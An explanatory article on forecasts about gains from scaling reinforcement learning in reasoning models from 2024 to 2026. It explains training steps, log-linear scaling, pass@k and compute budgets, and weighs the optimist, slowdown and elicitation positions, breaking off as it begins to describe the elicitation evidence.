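# Forecasts of gains from scaling reinforcement learning in reasoning models, 2024–2026, and how they fared

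## What RL training of reasoning models is, and how a forecast about it can be scored

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and other laboratories soon followed. These models were set apart by a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. At first, this stage cost little compared with the rest of training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated that RL for one early model, DeepSeek's R1, cost around $1 million, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on the earlier part of training. Forecasters began to argue about what would happen once laboratories spent ten, a hundred or a thousand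 times as much on RL.

### One step of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the reasoning model of that name, reports 30 trillion tokens in the main pretraining phase. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, but pretraining does not train it to work through a hard problem and arrive at a checked answer.

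RL training starts from there. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese laboratory, described a training run for a model named R1-Zero. Each step uses 32 questions, and the current model writes 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512. Each attempt is initially limited to 32,768 tokens. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program then compares each final answer with the known one or, for a coding problem, runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and following the required layout earns another of equal weight. The quality of the reasoning isn't rewarded, so a muddled argument that reaches the right answer earns as much as a clear one.

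The software next compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, ignoring the layout reward, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, with limits on how much one step can change the model. Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

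If all 16 attempts at a question fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that training step. For this reason, Microsoft AI, which generates 128 attempts per problem, checks the first 16 before generating the rest and drops the problem if none of them succeeds or more than 80% do. So RL training can only reinforce what the model already manages occasionally. That does not settle whether it adds new abilities, since the model changes at every step and a problem out of reach at step 100 may come within reach by step 5,000.

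How answers are checked matters as much as the model. Microsoft AI checked them with mathematical software, test cases and, for some, another AI model. It also rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, because a lucky guess would otherwise earn a reward.

### Two budgets

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes RL compute, which is used for RL during training, from inference compute, which is used to run the model after release. The two are easy to confuse because RL training consists largely of running the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which some processors only write attempts while others update the model. The work of both groups counts as RL compute because the laboratory pays for it once.

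The cost of an RL run is fixed, while the cost of inference grows with every answer. Suppose an RL run costs $50 million and the finished model writes 10 billion answers. The run then costs half a cent per answer, or a quarter of a cent if usage doubles. If each answer also takes two cents of inference, the second 10 billion answers cost as much in inference as the first. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the price of reaching any fixed level of ability has been falling fast.

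The budgets are separate but linked. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, without any explicit reward for length, so the RL run that raised its scores also increased the compute needed for each answer.

### Log-linear scaling

Most forecasts about RL rest, openly or not, on one formula:

score = a + b × log10(compute)

Here *a* is the score at one unit of compute, whatever the unit is, and *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. This is called log-linear scaling. In an invented example, the score starts at 30% and *b* is 15 points.

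| RL compute (units) | Score | Compute added in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – |
| 10 | 45% | 9 |
| 100 | 60% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |

Going from 30% to 75% is a gain of 45 points, or three tenfold steps, and takes 1,000 times the compute. The next 15 points take another 9,000 units, nine times all the compute used up to then. Each point multiplies the total by about 1.17, so the point after 30% takes a sixth of a unit and the point after 75% takes about 166 units.

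On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, this relationship appears as a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such a line looks like steady progress even though the costs behind it grow exponentially, and uses the chart OpenAI published for o1 as its main example. The formula predicts the same 15-point gain from raising spending from $1 million to $10 million as from $1 billion to $10 billion, but only the first increase is negligible for a large laboratory.

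The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, since one more row in the table would put the score at 105%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling set by the model and the training recipe. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they treat the straight line as an approximation to the middle of such a curve, valid only within the range they measured.

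The two shapes are hard to tell apart early enough to help a forecaster. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and found the fits often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended the runs to almost twice the compute, one stayed closer to the line, while the other bent and the line increasingly overshot it. Public forecasts extrapolate much further, to a hundred or a thousand times the compute.

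### One attempt or many

A score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) usually means pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, all 64 attempts fail with probability 0.95^64, or a little under 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%. A model that rarely succeeds on one try will usually produce at least one right answer in 64, but this is useful only if something can pick that answer out.

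Across a whole benchmark, repeated attempts raise the score by less than the calculation implies, because success rates differ between problems. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest has the same pass@1, but a pass@64 of about 50%. Cheng and colleagues measured this on BoxNet, a planning task, where a base model had a pass@1 of 3.8% and solved only 34.0% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. If the success rate had been 3.8% on every problem, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Most of the problems must therefore have had success rates of around one in a thousand or lower.

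Pass@1 can therefore rise while pass@k falls, if training makes a model reliable on some problems but unable to solve others it could solve before. Arguments over whether RL adds abilities rely heavily on this possibility and on experiments that sample base models hundreds of times.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a measurable quantity, and a condition under which the prediction applies. For RL the condition is usually an amount of compute. "If RL compute grows a hundredfold by the end of next year, scores on this benchmark will rise by 30 points" has all three. If compute grows only tenfold, the forecast remains untested.

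The same Epoch AI essay that estimated the cost of R1's training contains one well-specified forecast and one vague one. Its author gives roughly a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI will beat top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. In his test, the AI gets any mathematical statement, has 30 days to find a proof or disproof, and must be right more often than any individual human would be in the same time. Because the forecast has a date, a quantity, a condition and a probability, a standard scoring rule applies. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This forecast would score about 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, with lower being better. Staging the contest would still be awkward. The author also expects "much better results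 soon" as laboratories raise their RL budgets by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That forecast has a condition of sorts, but "soon" is not a date and "much better" is not a quantity, so almost any outcome would fit.

Even well-made forecasts are hard to score, partly because laboratories seldom disclose their RL compute. DeepSeek is the most open of the early developers, yet outsiders still disagree about how much it used. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and used about 20% as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues estimated 3.75% for R1-Zero. The steps, attempts per step and maximum length that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero imply at most about 0.2 trillion tokens. R1 and R1-Zero were separate runs, so the figures need not match, but a five- to tenfold uncertainty is large compared with a tenfold increase in compute.

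Several inputs also change at once. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, and the score jumped at that point, which could have been the effect of more RL or of longer reasoning. Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains over thousands of steps, but in its main run on science and mathematics it moved to newer base models partway through and raised the length limit in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. A step late in that run could use far more compute than an early one, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight against compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents a similarly smooth RL curve for a model whose pretraining the company had rebuilt over the previous nine months. The curve itself may be sound, but comparing the finished model with its predecessor shows little about what RL contributed.

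Benchmarks can understate gains when scores approach the maximum. MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, so any successor can gain at most three points, however much better it is. Shen and colleagues found that as stronger models neared the maximum on easy chess puzzles, their measured gain per tenfold increase shrank, so they fitted their main law to harder puzzles. Wrong answer keys lower the highest achievable score. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a flawless solver scores about 95%, and a forecast of 98% fails regardless of how well RL works. Such errors are common enough that Microsoft AI built a filter for them in its training problems. When its strongest solver usually missed the official answer, a judge compared that answer with the solver's consensus answer without knowing which was which. The company discarded the problem if the judge preferred the solver's answer.

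Three positions on RL emerged after o1. Optimists expect more RL compute to keep bringing large, rapid gains for years, across a widening range of tasks. Others expect a short burst of gains while RL spending catches up with the rest of the training budget, then a slowdown as each further tenfold increase becomes too expensive. A third group makes the elicitation claim, which is that RL training gets a model to do reliably what its base model could already do, without adding new abilities.

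## The case that more RL compute brings fast, sustained gains

The optimistic position dates from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. The accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited the model's abilities to large-scale RL and claimed that its performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning" and with more time spent thinking. In a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's earlier general model, GPT-4o, solved 9.3% of the problems, the preview of o1 solved 44.6%, and the full version solved 74.4%.

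### What the launch charts show

The post's evidence for scaling is a two-panel chart that plots o1's pass@1 on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. The left panel shows training compute, and the right panel shows the compute the model used to answer. Scores rise fairly smoothly with compute in both panels, but OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes. The gap between two dots could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase, so the chart doesn't show how much each tenfold increase in compute adds to the score.

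OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling RL differed substantially from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them. An optimist could find this encouraging, since scaling pretraining takes ever more human text while a model in RL training generates its own attempts, but OpenAI did not yet know where the limits lay.

Outsiders soon found the same pattern on a smaller scale. *T1* (2025), a January preprint about an open model, notes that earlier published work had found only modest gains from RL on complex reasoning. Its chart shows AIME accuracy rising with both RL training and the cap on answer length. It covers the model before RL and after 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the run, with caps from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The range is narrow, though, because going from 30% to 100% of the run is a little over a threefold increase in training, or about half of a tenfold step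 on a log scale.

The chart in OpenAI's o3 launch livestream covers a much wider range. It plots AIME scores for successive versions of o1 and o3 and places the final o3 at ten times o1's compute. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI concluded that it most likely shows RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scores around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with so little compute in total, pretraining included, would probably be hopeless at AIME problems. If Epoch AI is right, scores had risen across four tenfold steps, and an optimist who projected two or three more was extending the trend by less than its observed length. But this chart gives no absolute amounts either, so the next steps could cost millions of dollars or billions.

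In its written announcement of 16 April 2025, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) reported the same "more compute = better performance" trend in RL that it had seen when pretraining its GPT models. It had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. Because both increased together, it is unclear how much of the total gain came from RL. OpenAI also reported that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and response time, so longer answers probably don't explain the whole gain. But o3 differed from o1 in other ways, including RL training in the use of tools such as web search.

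### Three months from o1 to o3

OpenAI first announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 99 days after the o1 post. That day, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown posted that "we have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue" (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). His colleague Nat McAleese wrote, in a post reproduced in the newsletter article *o3 oh my*, that the improvement came from scaling up RL further than OpenAI had for o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* gave the same explanation and reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models typically solved 2%. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop FrontierMath, had thought that level was at least a year away.

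The announcement followed a month of public speculation that larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* described the industry as beginning to climb its next hill. Optimists cared about the pace at least as much as the scores, because this step had taken three months, while a new pretrained generation had typically taken one to two years. Jason Wei, a research scientist at OpenAI speaking for himself, presented the scaling of next-word prediction as the first paradigm and the scaling of RL on chains of thought as the second in his lecture slides, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*. He expected scaling to keep determining how the field advances.

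The three-month figure is the 99-day gap between two announcements. OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until April 2025, 216 days after the preview of o1, and Epoch AI counted four months between the two models' releases. If RL compute rose tenfold from one model to the next, the 99-day gap implies growth of nearly 5,000-fold a year, the four-month gap 1,000-fold, and the 216-day gap about 50-fold. OpenAI had also reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so the public dates are a poor guide to how long either model took to develop. Even 50-fold a year is very fast, but a forecast based on the shortest gap would put RL compute after one year a hundred times higher than a forecast based on the longest.

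### Amodei's "crossover point"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the case in terms of money in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote it a week after DeepSeek released R1, and he was defending American limits on chip sales to China, an argument that depends on large quantities of chips being important.

Amodei described three processes. The first is ordinary scaling. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points. The second is that better methods and hardware make each level of ability cheaper to reach. He guessed that this cut costs about fourfold a year, and argued that companies spend the savings on training smarter models. The third is that a new thing to scale occasionally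 comes along, and in 2024 it was RL on chains of thought.

Because RL was new, Amodei wrote, every company was still spending little on it, and "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". Companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions. He called this moment a "crossover point", when a powerful method is early on its scaling curve and so improves quickly. He argued that this explained R1, because for a while several companies could produce a good reasoning model if they had a strong pretrained one. He expected that to stop being true as everyone moved up the curve. Epoch AI, which quoted the passage, could not tell whether the two dollar figures were estimates for real models or hypothetical.

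In that essay Amodei confined the large gains to "certain select, objectively measurable tasks", such as mathematics, coding competitions and similar reasoning. His claim was broader by February 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that RL, unlike pretraining, had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that other companies had published log-linear results on mathematics contests, and that Anthropic found the same pattern across many other kinds of task. He thought RL was scaling just as pretraining had. He gave no figures, so outsiders have to take the claim about other tasks on trust.

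Amodei supported his expectation of broad gains with an analogy to pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly fictional text and generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a numerical pattern from a list of house sizes and prices. He argued that RL training is likewise expanding, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and that generalization should follow.

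Patel objected that laboratories were paying for custom training exercises in using Excel or a web browser, which a system that could learn on the job as people do would not need. Amodei answered that the exercises were meant to provide variety, not to cover every skill. This is plausible, but pretraining got its variety ready-made from the internet, while laboratories have to construct RL tasks. Amodei was almost certain that AI would handle verifiable work, including software engineering from start to finish, within one or two years. He was less sure about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

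### Forecasters outside the laboratories

In early 2025, Epoch AI expected "much better results soon", partly because of R1's training curve and partly because of a precedent in Go. DeepMind had improved quickly by scaling up compute in the years before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and had surprised most forecasters. The essay predicted a similar leap in mathematics. Unlike Amodei, though, it predicted that the leap would stay narrow for some time, because RL works best where a computer can check answers cheaply. Software can verify a proof almost for free, whereas judging a video edit takes an expensive human opinion. The essay therefore predicted that AI able to reliably operate a computer would arrive significantly later than AI that excelled at reasoning.

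SemiAnalysis, a paid newsletter about the chip and AI industries, went further in June 2025, arguing that scaling RL was the critical path to further AI capabilities. In January 2026, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) declared this thesis confirmed in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Their main evidence is that OpenAI, by their account, built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

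That comparison would be close to a natural experiment, with the base model held fixed while RL compute grew. But SemiAnalysis gives no source for its claim that the models share a base model, and training after pretraining involves more than RL compute. It also acknowledges that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs over the same period. SemiAnalysis sells research to customers who follow this spending and was judging its own forecast, so its conclusion needs outside confirmation.

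### The argument, premise by premise

The case starts from how little laboratories were spending on RL. If a laboratory spends $50 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on RL, raising the RL budget tenfold to $10 million increases the total by 18%, from $51 million to $60 million. A second tenfold increase, to $100 million, brings the total to $150 million, about three times the original. Two tenfold increases in pretraining would have cost about $5 billion. A third tenfold increase in RL would cost far more than the first two, taking the total to just over $1 billion.

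The next premise is that returns are log-linear, so the first gains take the least compute and a laboratory can make several in quick succession. The o3 chart is the best published support because its line spans four tenfold steps, but it covers only one company and one mathematics contest. Amodei's claim about a wide variety of tasks would fill this gap if Anthropic published the curves.

Fast, sustained gains also require enough money and chips. Amodei argued that AI companies own far more chips than they use to train their best-known models. Even DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, while Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL stage cost roughly $1 million. Amodei was sure that several American companies would have millions of chips by 2026–2027, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. For companies spending that much, a $1 billion RL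 run is an ordinary business decision.

Optimists also assume that laboratories will not run out of checkable problems to train on. Kourabi and Patel reported that more than 35 companies were supplying such problems by selling training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. They wrote that a copy of a website cost about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds.

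Programming tasks are easier to produce in bulk. One automated pipeline started with 450,000 code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub, kept those whose tests failed before the change and passed after it, applied other filters, and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Under 5% survived, but DeepSeek used only 24,667 such tasks to train its V3.2 model. A few hundred websites at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars, a small sum compared with the RL budgets that Amodei foresaw. Prices are weaker evidence about quality, or about whether the supply of varied tasks can grow tenfold as easily as the number of chips.

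Efficiency gains would add to the effect of higher spending. Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual gain was about training in general, and he did not say whether it applied to RL. If it did, a lab that raised its RL spending tenfold in a year would get the effect of a 40-fold increase, or 1.6 orders of magnitude.

These premises support fast gains better than sustained ones. The first gains come quickly because spending on RL starts small, but that advantage disappears once RL is a large part of total spending. After that, sustaining fast gains requires total budgets to keep growing rapidly or methods to keep improving. Amodei expected both. He thought smarter models were valuable enough that companies would keep spending as much as they could afford.

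### Four claims to check

The position amounts to four claims, each of which can turn out false while the others hold.

1. **RL compute will grow by orders of magnitude.** Going from Amodei's $1 million to hundreds of millions of dollars is more than two tenfold steps, and going to $1 billion is three. He set no deadline for the spending, but he thought AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026–2027, so the growth should be visible by then. Cheaper chips and better methods mean that dollars and FLOP have to be counted separately.

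2. **Scores will keep rising as RL compute grows.** In its strict form, the claim is that each tenfold step adds about the same number of points on a test that still has room at the top. It fails if the gains shrink while scores are well short of the maximum. A weaker form, that scores go on rising by some amount, is much easier to satisfy and much less interesting.

3. **Progress will be faster than in the pretraining era.** Checking this takes one yardstick that covers models from well before and well after September 2024. Release dates won't do, since a company can ship smaller improvements more often. Faster progress would also need tracing back to RL rather than to the other inputs that changed alongside it.

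4. **The gains will spread beyond mathematics and code.** Amodei expected this, and Epoch AI doubted it for the near term. OpenAI's own results for o1 were mixed. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, o1's pass@1 was 33 points above GPT-4o's in physics but only 8 points above it in biology, and human raters did not prefer the o1 preview's answers on some language tasks. Tests for this claim should resemble paid work and be hard to grade automatically. OpenAI's GDPval is one candidate, with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations and expert judges who choose between the model's work and a professional's. If laboratories have bought training environments that closely resemble those tasks, however, a higher score shows only that RL works where they apply it.

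## The case for a fast rise followed by a slowdown

The optimists' argument implies a limit, because the early gains that take little compute run out once RL takes up a large share of the training budget. From the spring of 2025, several forecasters tried to estimate when that would happen. They accepted that o1 and o3 were large improvements, and some expected more to follow, but they doubted that the pace could hold for years.

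### When RL compute catches up

In May 2025 Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, published the most explicit version of the argument. OpenAI had raised RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3, and he counted four months between the releases, so he estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, or between 250-fold and 10,000-fold a year. The total compute behind the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. RL compute is part of that total, so it could grow at the faster rate only until it made up most of the total.

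The date depends on how far apart the two stood. The largest runs had passed 10^26 FLOP. One of them was xAI's Grok 3, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. OpenAI had not published a figure for o1, so the essay uses DeepSeek's R1 as a stand-in, because the two models scored about equally on benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate for R1's RL stage was 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves a gap of

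10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^23) ≈ 170

A factor of 170 is about 2.2 tenfold increases, which would take seven months at three months each or eleven months at five months each. Counting from May 2025, RL would catch up between December 2025 and April 2026, which fits the essay's conclusion that the two would probably converge by 2026.

The largest runs would also keep growing in the meantime, which delays the meeting point. The table shows the result for three starting points. The last is ten times the R1 figure, where o3 would be if o1 had matched R1.

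| RL compute at the start (FLOP) | Gap to 10^26 | Months to close, largest runs fixed | Months to close, largest runs growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1,000× | 9–15 | 11–20 |
| 6 × 10^23 | 170× | 7–11 | 8–15 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 17× | 4–6 | 4–8 |

A tenfold error in the starting figure moves the catch-up date by only three to seven months, so the weak evidence about o1's compute matters little. The growth rate matters more, and it is estimated from only two models. If RL compute was growing 50-fold a year, as the 216 days between the public releases of the o1 preview and o3 imply, catching up from R1's level would take about two years.

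Amodei expected RL spending to reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Training DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and around $6 million in computing time. At that price, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy on the order of 10^26 FLOP. By this rough estimate, the spending Amodei expected would use up the headroom by itself.

After the two converge, a tenfold step in RL takes about 20 months instead of three to five. If each tenfold step adds 15 points to a score, as in the invented example earlier, RL adds 45 points a year at four months a step but 9 at fourfold annual growth. Gains slow because the laboratory can't scale RL as quickly, even though each step still adds as much.

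Even fourfold growth may not last. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimated that the raw compute of the leading training systems had been growing about 3.55-fold a year, largely because companies were spending more. At that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he found borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending levels off, only cheaper chips would drive growth, at about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly seven years. A commenter who modelled chip production instead of spending put the later growth rate at about 1.56-fold a year, at which a tenfold increase would take about five years.

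Also in May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view of the near term in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. He guessed that companies had enough chips for about 30 times the RL compute of o3. If RL compute kept growing at the pace of the jump from o1 to o3, it would reach that level in four to seven months.

Josh You hedged his forecast. He did not know how OpenAI counted training compute, and he thought better data or algorithms might explain most of the progress so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. The published curves looked roughly log-linear to him, so he expected that the next few increases in compute could bring "dramatic and rapid improvements". He also gave weight to the confidence of people at OpenAI and Anthropic who could see the next models, and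 thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling "in either scale or capabilities".

### The supply of problems

RL could also stall before it reached the size of the largest runs. The Epoch AI essay raises three doubts:

- Laboratories might not find, write or generate enough varied and difficult problems.
- Skills learned on mathematics and code might not carry over to fuzzier work.
- A laboratory may have to run many parallel experiments to learn which problems and rewards work, and the cost of the final run leaves them out. If it spends nine dollars on experiments for each dollar on the final run, it reaches its budget limit one tenfold step sooner.

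A central objection of Nesov's was the shortage of problems. Checkable tasks may have to be made by hand, and nobody had shown publicly what happens when a laboratory trains for very long on the limited number it can make. The number and quality of the tasks, or the size of the base model, might force training to stop early, and a laboratory might then be unable to spend even $100 million usefully on RL, however many chips it owned. In his LessWrong post, Nesov wrote that there was still no public evidence that RL scaled usefully beyond a modest amount of training or generalized far beyond competition mathematics and coding. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

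This worry has some basis in how RL training works. A model learns nothing from problems it always solves, so as it improves on a fixed set, developers need new, harder problems to make use of additional compute.

The severity of the shortage depends on who makes the environments. Greenblatt believed that the number of useful environments was already the main limit on RL in May 2025, although he expected companies to expand the supply fast. Redwood Research expected human labour to slow RL down if people had to build most of them, but RL could keep growing more easily if AI models or simple programs could generate them. By early 2026, Epoch AI was warning that much of the additional compute would be wasted without varied, high-quality tasks. It also cited a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. A few hundred copied websites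 would cost only a few million dollars, so the larger figure suggests that at least one company did not expect environments to be cheap. It also suggests that a well-funded company can reduce the shortage by spending more.

### Ord's forecast

In October 2025, Toby Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still used less compute for RL than for pretraining, but probably not much less. He wrote that scaling RL another tenfold beyond GPT-5, released that August, might bring another jump in reasoning ability. After that he expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

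Ord forecast that a laboratory could no longer get a large improvement from a small increase in training spending, though he did not forecast that RL would stop working. Further gains would have to come mainly from inference compute, which the company pays for with every answer. He based this on his estimate that scores rise much more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data on RL scaling were thin.

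Ord soon loosened the forecast. The November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from a further tenfold or hundredfold increase. In October he had closed by writing that the field may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence, and in November he wrote that it may be losing it. The first change matters more. If RL compute grows fourfold a year after GPT-5, it will reach ten times GPT-5's level in the spring of 2027 and a hundred times near the end of 2028. To score the forecast, an outsider would also need to know how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

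### Patel's argument from what laboratories buy

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued against people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example AI that could automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a few years and were also enthusiastic about scaling RL. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, custom training in Excel and web browsers is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He later put his objection to this training to Amodei.

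He supported this with a remark by the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributed benchmark gains partly to billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and worked answers. Millidge compared the practice to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' reasoning into code, and it moved him slightly towards longer timelines.

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher there answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that an AI lab could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but he thought it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one biology lab prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. Most jobs consist of many such tasks, which change from day to day.

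Patel considered two replies. The first is that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that a company with this plan would not need to teach its models to make a consultant's slides. The second reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it at work. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company.

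The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it ignores timing and money. A company that expects models to learn on the job in 2028 can still earn revenue from Excel skills in 2026, so buying the training is little evidence of what it expects later. The same applies to the consultant's slides. The macrophage example holds up better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it bears more on how much paid work AI can take over than on how fast models improve.

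Patel also criticized the evidence for RL scaling. Pretraining had followed a clean trend across many orders of magnitude of compute, and he accused optimists of using that record to lend credibility to RL, which had no well-fitted public trend. He still expected AGI within a decade or two and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but thought models might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people.

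### Three predictions that are often run together

These writers made three different predictions, and few of them made all three, though readers often take them all to be saying just that the RL boom will end.

| | RL compute will grow more slowly | Each tenfold increase buys little | AI progress as a whole will slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Josh You) | Yes, probably by 2026 | No, gains looked log-linear, as in pretraining | "May", for reasoning models |
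| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Yes, once RL uses up the available chips | No, for at least two or three more tenfold steps | Possibly |
| Ord | Yes, once it stops being cheap | Yes | Compute will contribute less |
| Nesov | Possibly, for lack of tasks, and total compute slows after about 2028 | Unknown | Possibly for decades, without new methods |
| Patel | No forecast | Probably, citing Ord | Not clearly, but AGI is a decade or two away |

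The predictions are logically separate. Growth in RL compute can slow while each tenfold increase still yields as much as the last, as the fall from 45 points a year to 9 showed. Returns can also be poor from the start without anyone noticing, as long as compute grows several hundredfold a year.

Progress also depends on better algorithms, which Greenblatt estimated were worth about a 4.5-fold increase in compute each year, on top of 3.5-fold growth in compute itself. Combined, that is about 16-fold a year, or 1.2 tenfold steps. If the same rate applied to RL, the invented 15-point benchmark would gain about 18 points a year after convergence. That is twice the gain from compute alone, but only a third of the roughly 55 points a year before convergence. He also expected progress to slow perhaps two or three years after growth in total compute did.

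TechRepublic's coverage of the Epoch AI essay was less careful. Its headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*, changed "may" to "will" and applied a date that Josh You had given for compute to innovation.

In 2026 Patel offered prizes for answers to several questions about AI, including why progress had not slowed more. Goedecke explains the puzzle in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* A model in RL training has to finish a task before the software can grade it, and harder tasks take longer. If an attempt runs ten times as long, the laboratory uses about ten times as much compute to get one grade. On that reasoning, each unit of RL compute should teach a model less as tasks lengthen.

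## The case that RL training only draws out what the base model already has

Forecasters who expected a slowdown worried mostly about limits outside the model, such as money, chips and the supply of good problems. If the elicitation claim is right, the base model itself limits how far RL can go, however much a laboratory spends.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) presented the best-known evidence. It compared base models with their RL-trained versions by giving each up to 1,024 attempts at the same problems. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later named the paper a runner-up for its best paper award.

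### Giving the base model a thousand tries

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k as well as pass@1. They reasoned that if RL training teaches a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

They tested three kinds of task:

- For mathematics they used LLaMA-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the 2024 AIME.
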